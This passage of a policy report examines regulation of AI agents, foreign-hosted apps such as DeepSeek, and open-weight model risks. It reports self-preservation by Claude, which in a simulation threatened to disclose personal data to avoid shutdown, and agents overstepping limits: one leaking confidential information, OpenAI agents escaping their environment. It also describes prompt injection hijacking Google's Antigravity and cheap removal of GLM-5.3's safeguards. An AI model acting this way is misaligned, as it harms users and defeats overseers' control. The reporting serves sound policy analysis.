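The sums were small and newer models have replaced the ones Anthropic used, so the trials are a poor guide to how often agents fail today. Anthropic also changed the models and the oversight tools together, making it hard to tell which helped. The contrast between the two offices is more useful, because the same system did much better with one group of customers than with another. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the researchers could not have foreseen all the ways people would try to manipulate it. A developer's tests of a model before release would be even less likely to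 find such problems.

Incompetence was the main problem in the vending trials, but another Anthropic experiment from 2025 tested what an agent might do when its goal conflicted with its operators' plans. Researchers put Claude in a simulated company, gave it access to internal emails and told it to pursue a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down. It reasoned that it could not pursue the goal offline, and it threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. The simulation shows only that such behaviour is possible. But the threat depended on permission to read and send email, which many office assistants have.

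Agents have also caused trouble outside experiments. Gardhouse and colleagues describe several cases:

- A group that was probably sponsored by the Chinese state reportedly used agents based on Claude for cyber-espionage.
- Hidden instructions in a website caused Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to steal a user's credentials and code.
- A start-up's agent disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outside party. It then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

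In the espionage case, the operators intended the harm. An outsider redirected Antigravity against its own user, and the start-up's agent caused harm without any attacker. A defence against one of these may not prevent the others. Better customer screening might have stopped the spies, for example, but the start-up was a legitimate customer.

Harm can also come from the interaction of several systems that each seem to work properly. Gardhouse and colleagues cite adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. Research found that these algorithms, which were much simpler than today's agents, had colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. An inspector who examined only one station's software could have missed the problem, because it depended on how a competitor's software responded.

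### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before companies used agents widely. Most agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but that alone brings few duties. The more demanding duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice.

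The test therefore depends largely on intended use, which is hard to determine for an agent that can do many jobs. Suppose the German manufacturer from the earlier example uses an agent to buy parts. Purchasing is not on the list, so the agent is probably not high-risk, although it can spend the firm's money. If the firm then tells the agent to rank job applicants, that use falls in a listed area, and the firm may take on the legal duties of a provider because it has changed the system's purpose. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider would have to supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. It could avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.

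Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would make it harder for providers to avoid the high-risk category. To stay out of it, the provider of a general-purpose system would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Agents do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

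Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that agents undermine: that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. The purchasing agent's boundaries change whenever the firm connects a new tool, and its risks change with the websites it visits and the suppliers it deals with. The firm is supposed to be only the user, but it decides much of what the agent can do.

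#### Five problems for the Act

Gardhouse and colleagues test the Act against five problems: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. They concentrate on high-risk agents that run on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the combination the Act covers most fully. The purchasing agent would get less scrutiny than the agents they discuss.

The Act requires high-risk systems to perform accurately, robustly and consistently. Accuracy is easy to measure for image-recognition software because each image has a correct label. It is much harder to define for an agent that distributes limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Robustness, meaning stable behaviour in changing conditions, suits agents better. But the Act treats it mainly as protection against technical faults, through measures such as backup systems, which would not have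 helped Claude's vending business.

Misuse can come from criminals who run their own agents or from attackers who hijack someone else's. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers misuse in more detail than the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Under the code, providers of models with systemic risk must assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also test models with tools attached, as they would work in an agent. Even so, filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and an attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent.

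Agents create a privacy problem because they carry information from one setting to another. An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to share the patient's medical history with the clinic, but it should not share their finances, even if it can read both. European data protection law remains the main safeguard against this. It requires organisations to assess the privacy risks of sensitive projects in advance. This works well when they know what data they will process and why, but with an agent they may learn this only once it is running.

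Equity covers both how fairly agents make decisions and who benefits from using them. If good agents can negotiate better prices or find better jobs, people who cannot afford one may fall behind even if no agent treats them unfairly. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act falls short on both fair decisions and the distribution of benefits.

They also find the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for agents. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene, but companies buy agents largely to avoid that kind of supervision. An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at its log, and by then it may be too late for a stop button to help.

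#### Responsibility spread over many parties

Several companies usually contribute to an agent, which creates what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice after reading instructions that a criminal hid on a supplier's website. The model's developer could have trained it to resist such instructions better. The company that built the agent could have restricted payments to approved suppliers. The manufacturer could have set a lower spending limit or required a clerk's approval. Each can plausibly say that another was better placed to prevent the loss.

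The Act deals with this mainly by requiring model developers to describe their models' limits to the companies that build systems, and requiring those companies to inform users. But a developer cannot describe risks that arise only after someone else has chosen the tools, and it may give only general warnings about the risks it knows. Gardhouse and colleagues are also concerned that the Act requires comparatively little of deployers. Deployers of high-risk systems have to monitor the systems' performance and keep logs, although their choices about tools and permissions may affect what can go wrong more than anyone else's.

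### Rules written for agents

Few countries have firm rules on what agents may do. Qiao and colleagues reviewed the public arrangements of 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, constraining permissions and controlling deployment.

#### China's agent policy

China has gone further than most in treating agents as a separate subject. On 8 May 2026 its internet regulator, its economic planning agency and its industry ministry issued a joint policy on them, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The policy calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

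- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users should keep the right to know what an agent decides by itself and the final say over those decisions. Agents should not exceed the authority users give them. This approach regulates individual actions, which suits agents better than a single label for the whole product. For example, an office assistant could file documents by itself, ask before emailing a customer, and leave signing contracts to its user.

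The policy also divides agents by where they are used. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to allow and to apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and ordinary office work, the government would rely mostly on companies' self-assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation. For important applications, the policy proposes exploring blockchain and similar technologies to create verifiable records of what agents do.

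Much of this is a plan for future rules. The policy often tells officials to "study" or "explore" a measure, and a considerable part of it promotes the use of agents in industry and public services. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

Technical standards are supplying some of the details. In June, China issued its first national standard for connecting agents, which includes a unified identity system (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). Identity matters for accountability because a bank or website that receives an instruction from an agent needs to know whose agent it is. A major standards body has also published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

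Twenty Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, adopted a voluntary convention on agents in November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which include strengthening security and user protection but also deploying agents faster in industry.

#### Software and robots in Chinese courts

The May policy covers preventing harm in more detail than the question of who pays for it. China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, addressed that question on 7 September in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), which sets out 24 articles of guidance for judges in AI disputes. The guidance is judicial policy and creates no new law, but it carries considerable practical authority, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

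Under ordinary fault liability, which applies unless another law provides otherwise, an injured person must show that the developer, provider or user was at fault. The AI system itself cannot bear responsibility. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what precautions its developer and provider took, and how far its user could foresee and control the harm.

Physical products face stricter liability rules. In Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), the law professor Sun Haoliang explains that self-driving cars and similar products fall under product liability because they directly affect people's bodies and property. The main issue in a dispute is then whether the product was defective, and judges consider its capacity to learn and how much control its user had. Generative AI mostly produces digital information, so fault liability applies in principle, even in high-risk fields such as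 medicine and finance, where providers owe a higher duty of care. *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026) reports that in June a Hangzhou judge had already outlined "layered liability" for harm by AI-powered robots.

Software agents fit this division badly. An agent that empties a bank account has done more than produce information, but it has no body. If a warehouse robot crushes a pallet of goods, the owner can argue that the robot was defective, but if a purchasing agent wastes the same amount of money, the owner would probably have to prove that somebody was careless, perhaps by failing to set a spending limit.

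Two features of the Chinese approach make this burden lighter. First, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that official commentary on the guidance raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users as systems become more autonomous. Second, Sun notes that if a company controls the relevant electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true. A company that expects to defend its agent in court therefore has a reason to keep good logs.

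According to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the judges on the court's adjudication committee also insisted that fault liability must not let companies take the profits without the responsibility. Courts could hold a provider liable for ignoring an obvious infringement even if nobody had complained to the provider.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, counts software as a product. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a defective agent damages a consumer's property, the consumer may not have to prove carelessness, but the directive usually does not cover purely financial losses.

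#### Singapore and the United States

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to define when a person must approve an action. It also recommends testing and monitoring, and holds that people remain accountable for what their agents do. The framework's approach is close to Rescorla's advice to limit the damage, and it addresses deployers, on whom the EU places comparatively few demands. Its weakness is that companies can ignore it without penalty.

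The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. It covers the security of agents, their ability to work together, and ways to identify them and control what they may access. These standards are also voluntary and leave liability to the courts. They could still influence lawsuits, since a judge deciding whether a company was careless may consider whether it followed recognised practice.

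| Rules | Permissions | Human approval | Records | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Deployers must follow the provider's instructions | People must be able to oversee and stop the system | Logs | Fines; other laws govern compensation |
| China's agent policy | Agents must stay within the user's authorisation | Some decisions belong to users alone; users have the final say | Verifiable records in important applications, still at an exploratory stage | Recalls in sensitive sectors |
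| China's court guidance | Greater autonomy can mean a higher duty of care for providers | Judges consider how much control the user had | Courts may presume against a company that withholds data | Fault by default; product liability for physical products |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on autonomy, tools and data | Approval at significant points | Monitoring | People remain accountable; no new liability rules |
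| NIST's standards work | Methods to identify and authorise agents | No binding requirement | Methods to trace actions to an agent and its user | No liability rules |

### Whether agent risk is only model risk

One objection to a separate category is that rules for agents would duplicate rules for models, because an agent is a model with ordinary software around it. The model makes the decisions, so a more reliable and better-behaved model makes a safer agent. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks are easier to reduce in the model. It is more efficient for one developer to train a model not to reproduce sensitive data than for every company that builds an agent to add its own filter. Qiao and colleagues include agents in their definition of frontier AI.

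This is partly right, but it leaves out what the deployer controls. The manufacturer can reduce its purchasing agent's spending limit from €50,000 to €500 without changing the model's weights, and this would cut the largest possible loss from one payment by 99 percent. Testing the model alone would not show which limit the firm had chosen. The definition that Qiao and colleagues use also allows for this, because the boundary of the frontier can shift with tools, permissions and operating environments.

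Experts disagree about whether limits on permission will hold as models improve. *China's Answer to AI Safety* (Ofonagoro, 2026) contrasts China's emphasis on controlling what agents may do with an American debate about slowing the development of frontier models. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios exaggerated because they think people can always restrict an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. Many American experts worry that agents will find ways around such restrictions.

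The Chinese experts are probably right about the modest model with access to payments, because it has no realistic way to alter a limit that the bank enforces on its own computers. Their argument is weaker for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because software also enforces its permissions. OpenAI's agents had restrictions too when they escaped their intended environment in August and compromised Hugging Face. A company that runs such a model as an agent needs limits that would survive an attack by the agent itself, and a spending cap or an approval button inside the agent's own software may not.

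## Foreign-hosted apps: risks that come from where the data goes

A foreign-hosted app is an app or interface that runs inference or stores data under another country's jurisdiction, so whatever users send it is subject to that country's government. The host can hand over users' prompts, files and account details, perhaps because its government orders it to. It can also change or censor the answers, or end the service. A spending cap can protect a firm from its own agent, but it doesn't limit what the host can do.

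These powers do not depend on how capable the model is. An employee who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot discloses the same information whether the model is mediocre or the best available. The most closely examined case is the chatbot app from DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou. The app became popular worldwide in January 2025, after the company released its R1 model, and within weeks regulators on several continents had acted against it.

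### Four facts behind "Chinese AI"

The phrase "Chinese AI" merges four facts that can vary independently:

- **Who trained the model.** Training determines any biases or hidden faults in the weights. DeepSeek trained R1 in China.
- **Who hosts it.** The host receives the prompts and can filter the answers. DeepSeek hosts its own chatbot on servers in China, but R1 is an open-weight model. SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) notes that Microsoft was already running R1 on its own servers.
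- **Who owns the app.** The owner decides what the app collects from a phone or computer, and regulators address their orders to it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company through a majority stake in its parent, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*.
- **Where the data is stored.** Authorities in that place can seize it. A government may also be able to compel a company under its jurisdiction to produce data that the company keeps abroad, so a server in Frankfurt does not by itself put data beyond a foreign state's reach.

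For DeepSeek's own app, the answer to all four questions is China. If an American company offers a chat app that runs R1 on its own servers in Virginia, only the training took place in China.

Officials often overlook the difference between foreign-hosted apps and downloaded models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (April 2026) groups "low-cost, open-weight, and API-accessible systems" from China into a single inquiry, although a company that downloads the weights may send no data to China.

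### What investigators found

European and Korean regulators investigated DeepSeek's service rather than its model's abilities. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, acted first, sending DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

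The authority rejected that last argument in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers services to people in the EU, and Italians who had already registered could still use DeepSeek's website. The authority found that DeepSeek had not properly explained what it did with personal data or on what legal basis. It also found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, had not appointed an EU representative, and stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. It ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, immediately and indefinitely.

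South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) found that DeepSeek's app had sent data to four companies in China and the United States without users' consent. According to The Express Tribune (2025), the app sent users' prompts, along with device and network information, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it wanted to improve the user experience, and it told the PIPC that it had stopped sending prompts there on 10 April.

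The third investigation, in Germany, concerned the rules for sending personal data abroad. Under the GDPR, a company may send data to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. Otherwise, the company must usually provide its own safeguards, such as approved contract terms, that keep protection at the European level. The Commission has not made that decision for China. In a press release of 27 June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek had broken Article 46(1), which requires such safeguards. Kamp reasoned that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access companies' data and that users have no enforceable rights or effective legal remedies in China.

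DeepSeek itself disclosed that it stores data in China. The Italian and Berlin authorities based their case on what Chinese officials could demand, and on DeepSeek's failure to show that anything would prevent it. They did not document an instance of Chinese officials reading a user's chats.

#### The Select Committee's report

The US House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) took a much broader view. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), published on 16 April, made four main findings:

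1. The app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company.
2. DeepSeek covertly manipulates answers to fit CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
3. DeepSeek very probably used unlawful distillation to copy from leading US models.
4. DeepSeek appears to have used advanced Nvidia chips that the United States restricts from export to China.

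Only the first is entirely about the app. The military-linked company is the telecoms operator China Mobile. According to CyberScoop, the app collects data including chat histories, device details and typing rhythm. It also sent much of this data unencrypted, which exposed users to criminals as well as governments. But the committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", which is weaker than the claim in its summary that the app funnels data to China.

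The censorship finding concerns both the app and the model. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the committee's report described automated filtering of responses and built-in biases, and put the share of altered or suppressed responses at up to 85 percent. That figure is plausible only for politically sensitive questions, on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, because answers to ordinary requests, such as for a recipe, contain nothing to censor. A host can apply a filter after the model generates a response, so another company that hosts the model can leave the filter out. A bias in the weights would remain under the new host, although that company can try to reduce it with further training.

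The findings on distillation and chips concern how DeepSeek built the model. Deleting the app from a phone does nothing about either of them.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also combined the two subjects when it acted against DeepSeek in October 2026. According to a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), DHS warned that use of DeepSeek by officials or vendors could transfer sensitive data to China and that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The risk of data transfer depends on who hosts the model, but any malware or vulnerabilities in the model would come with its weights.

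| Finding or allegation | What it concerns | If a US company runs the model on its own servers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores chats and files in China | App and host | No longer applies, unless the company forwards them |
| The app sent prompts to Volcano Engine without consent | App | No longer applies |
| The app left data unencrypted | App | Depends on the new host's software |
| A filter suppressed political answers | Host | No longer applies |
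| Training built in political bias | Model | Remains, though further training may reduce it |
| DeepSeek copied from US models | How the model was trained | Remains |
| DeepSeek used restricted chips | How the model was trained | Remains |
| The model may contain malware or security flaws | Model | Remains possible |

### What each instrument can reach

Governments have used four main instruments against the app. Each binds somebody different.

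#### Data protection orders

A data protection order binds the company that runs the service even if it has no office in the country, but enforcing the order is difficult. According to The Spokesman-Review, Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but chose not to because she could not have collected the money in China. The Italian authority could threaten fines and even criminal penalties, but it faced the same obstacle.

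Such orders work better when the company wants to stay in the market. In South Korea, DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports. On 24 April the PIPC published its findings and recommended that the company delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that if DeepSeek accepted within 10 days, the recommendations would have the force of a correction order, and the company would have 60 days to report its progress.

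DeepSeek published a revised privacy policy in Korean, and downloads resumed on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes DeepSeek's acceptance of the recommendations as partial. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

#### Removal from app stores

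When a regulator cannot enforce the law against an app's owner, it can turn to the app stores. Apple and Google have European subsidiaries and assets that a European regulator can act against. On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop the transfers or make them lawful. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

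A platform that receives an Article 16 notice must review the complaint but need not agree with it. Google and Apple refused to block the app, according to *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, Berlin's data protection authority. At the end of 2025 the authority was planning to use the platforms' own complaint systems. If that failed, it could try out-of-court dispute settlement, though neither route guarantees removal.

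Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises the legal scholar Theodore Christakis's argument that the notice is the wrong tool. He argues that under European regulators' guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users has not made a "transfer", so DeepSeek may have broken other parts of the GDPR but not the part that Kamp cited. He also objects that a non-binding notice leaves Apple and Google to judge a complex privacy dispute. Christakis would use the DSA only against uncooperative companies with no EU base, and then through a binding order under Article 9, which the company could appeal.

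The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information can partly answer the point about transfers. The commissioner's annual report objects to DeepSeek passing the data on to Chinese processors, companies that handle data on DeepSeek's behalf, and that step does involve one company sending data to another. The point about the notice is harder to answer because the platforms' refusal left the regulator with nothing to enforce.

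Even a successful removal would only stop new installations from the store. The website would still work, as it did in Italy after the app disappeared. South Korea's suspension likewise covered only new downloads.

#### Bans on official devices

A government can decide what its own staff install without proving that anyone broke the law, so device bans came quickly. The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) lists Taiwan and Australia among the places already acting. At the end of January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies not to use DeepSeek because of the danger to national information security. Australia ordered DeepSeek removed from government systems on 4 February under the government's protective security rules.

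Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a bipartisan bill to ban the app from federal devices, introduced on 7 February, less than three weeks after R1's release. Federal agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Navy, and states such as New York, Tennessee and Virginia imposed their own bans.

These bans protect official data on official equipment. Their technical controls don't cover an official who uses DeepSeek on a personal phone, or anyone who works for a private company.

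#### Procurement rules

Procurement rules extend a government's control to the products it buys. The DHS order, published on 19 October 2026, requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and third-party services that use its models, and bars them from acquiring either. Complying takes much more than deleting an app, because an agency might use a translation or coding service without knowing which model it uses. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that these third-party uses will be hard to track, and that the order does not apply to private computers or personal use.

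Some procurement orders can also bind a government's suppliers. Under US federal supply-chain regulations (eCFR), an exclusion order can apply to agencies' prime contractors and subcontractors but not to other private companies. A software firm with no federal customers could therefore keep using an excluded product.

The DHS order is broader than needed to address the concern about data. It covers even an American service that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers and sends nothing to China. Only the department's other concern, about malware and flaws in the model itself, could justify removing that service, and that concern applies to foreign weights wherever they run.

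### When a domestic company forwards the prompts

All four instruments work best when the foreign company is visible. Suppose the German manufacturer from the earlier examples buys a note-taking tool from a company in Munich. To save money, the Munich company sends the text of each meeting to a model in China through an API and returns a summary. Its website mentions only "secure cloud processing".

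Neither removing DeepSeek from the app stores nor banning the app would affect the tool, because the employees never installed DeepSeek. In a July memo, DHS told federal agencies to monitor internet traffic for risks from DeepSeek, but the manufacturer's traffic would show only a connection to Munich. A procurement rule would work if the supplier truthfully told the buyer which models it used and where they ran. But the supplier might not know if it bought access from a reseller that moved requests between data centres according to price.

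The data protection case is stronger here than it was against DeepSeek. A German regulator can easily act against the Munich company. Sending a customer's data to a separate company in China is also clearly a transfer, so Christakis's objection does not apply. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for a customer also needs the customer's authorisation before it uses another processor. South Korea has enforced similar duties outside AI. The PIPC found that the payment company Kakao Pay had passed the personal data of all its users to China's Alipay without their consent.

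But a regulator can act only if it learns of the forwarding, and neither the manufacturer nor its employees would see any sign of it. Asking about the supplier's nationality would have reassured the manufacturer without revealing the forwarding. The manufacturer's best protection is a contract that names every host and storage region and requires the supplier to give notice before changing them.

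### China's proposed export controls

China's government is also concerned about AI crossing its border, but as an export. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites, apps or online software subscriptions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) adds that the targets include chip design and large computing clusters.

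The distinction depends on whether only data crosses the border or the model does too. When a bank in Frankfurt uses a Chinese model through an API, its prompts go to China and answers come back, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. If the developer installs the same model in a Frankfurt data centre, the technology itself has left China.

For the bank, by contrast, a local installation is the better option because it could keep customers' data in Germany. The API sends that data to China, which is what the Berlin regulator objected to. API access would therefore be the easiest arrangement for a Chinese developer of a restricted model to export, but the hardest to use under European data law.

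The effect may be limited, because the ministry expects most AI technologies to remain freely exportable. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. It accepted comments on the proposal until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain overseas transfers from the day the proposal was published.

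Beijing could also reverse the exemption for online access. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A foreign business that depends on one of those companies' services could lose access, and neither it nor its government would have a say in the decision.

### Europeans on American servers

For a German user, ChatGPT is a foreign-hosted app too. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with a valid warrant or similar order demand data that a US provider controls, even if the provider stores it in Europe. US sanctions can also force an American host to stop serving a customer.

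In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements that let companies send personal data to the United States. In the 2020 case, it found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans lacked an effective legal remedy. Kamp made much the same two complaints about China.

EU law now treats the United States and China differently. In 2023, after the US government had limited its surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints, the European Commission decided that US companies that join the Data Privacy Framework protect data adequately. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to that decision in September 2025. China offers Europeans no equivalent safeguards, but the American ones rest partly on a presidential order that a later president could revoke. If the decision were annulled or withdrawn, American AI companies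 would have to rely on safeguards under Article 46 of the GDPR, the article that Berlin's data protection authority accused DeepSeek of breaking.

The German manufacturer can reduce its exposure to American orders by choosing a European-owned host, running an open-weight model itself, or keeping its most sensitive documents out of AI services.

### Whether the bans are trade policy

China's foreign ministry said the US government ban politicised technology and asked Washington to withdraw it, according to ctsd's *Deepseek-Verbot* (2026), a commentary by a German consultancy. The objection has some support. ctsd notes that the ban rests on a judgement about geopolitical risk, and that no specific technical vulnerability or documented incident prompted it. The order also came during a wider campaign by Washington against Chinese drones, routers and electronics-testing laboratories. The Select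 Committee's complaints about chips and copying concern America's lead in AI more than chatbot users' privacy.

A common reply to Beijing's protest is that China itself blocks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other Western AI service. This makes the protest inconsistent, but it does not justify the American ban.

The regulators' treatment of other companies is better evidence. In March 2023 the same Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT returned about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes. In South Korea, the PIPC official Nam Seok acknowledged that ChatGPT also sends data abroad. Nam explained in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) that DeepSeek differed because it had neither informed its users nor obtained their permission. The PIPC let the app return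 once DeepSeek had changed its policies, which suggests that the measure was not meant to keep out a foreign competitor.

The American measures are harder to defend as data protection because they also cover copies of the model that send no data to China. But they need less justification than a ban on public use would, because a government choosing software for its own offices may reasonably reject a supplier on suspicion, as any cautious customer might. If the government extended the same rule to private companies, it should give them evidence that the danger remains when the model runs on an American server.

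## Open-weight models: release that cannot be undone

If the German manufacturer stops using a Chinese company's app and runs the same model on its own servers, its data no longer goes to China. That removes the main complaint in the privacy cases against DeepSeek's app but leaves two other problems, which debates about open weights often merge. The first affects everyone else, because criminals and hostile governments can also download published weights, and nobody can take the copies back. The second affects the manufacturer, because another company trained the model and it may have flaws the manufacturer cannot see.

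A measure that protects users from hidden flaws in a model may do nothing to prevent its misuse. If the United States banned its companies from using Chinese models, those companies would avoid any hidden flaws in them, but a hacker abroad could still download the same files.

### What release does to the world

After a model is released, users publish altered versions of it, called derivative models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. If Alibaba deleted its original files, the derivatives and all copies on private computers would remain.

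The developer also loses a host's powers, such as monitoring use and closing an abuser's account. Tse and colleagues describe partial substitutes, such as checking published derivatives of the model and looking for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models. These can reveal common kinds of misuse, but they cannot show what somebody does on their own machine.

The safeguards a developer trains into a model remain after release, but they are cheap to remove. The best recent evidence concerns GLM-5.3, whose weights the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) published in late August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a congressional report, which estimates that cutting the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent costs $4,400. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards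 at about $1,200. The two estimates may count different work, but an organised criminal group could afford either.

Some attackers would not need to alter the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards and succeeded between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.AI, so the comparison is not neutral.

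Hardware is a bigger obstacle to misuse than the safeguards. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk. But one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves.

#### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by filtering hazardous material out of its training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable defences available. In recent studies, models that never saw this material during pre-training resisted later attempts to teach them the skill much better than models that developers had corrected afterwards. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

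Moonshot AI took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reported in October that the company excluded cyberattack material from training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model scored 33 percent, so the exclusion removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

It is also unclear how durable this exclusion is. The strongest studies concern material that developers left out of pre-training, but Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. Unless K3's pre-training also left the material out, K3.1 Pro may retain knowledge that a little extra training could bring back.

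### Marginal risk

A dangerous ability in an open model adds little danger if criminals already have it from somewhere else. The usual way to take account of this is marginal risk:

**marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it does not**

The second term includes the harm that people could do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools. Suppose criminals break into 100 companies a year with what they have now, and a new open model would raise the number to 104. The marginal risk is four break-ins a year, even if the criminals use the new model for all 104.

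Government tests help to establish what closed models could already do. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The open model was so about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack.

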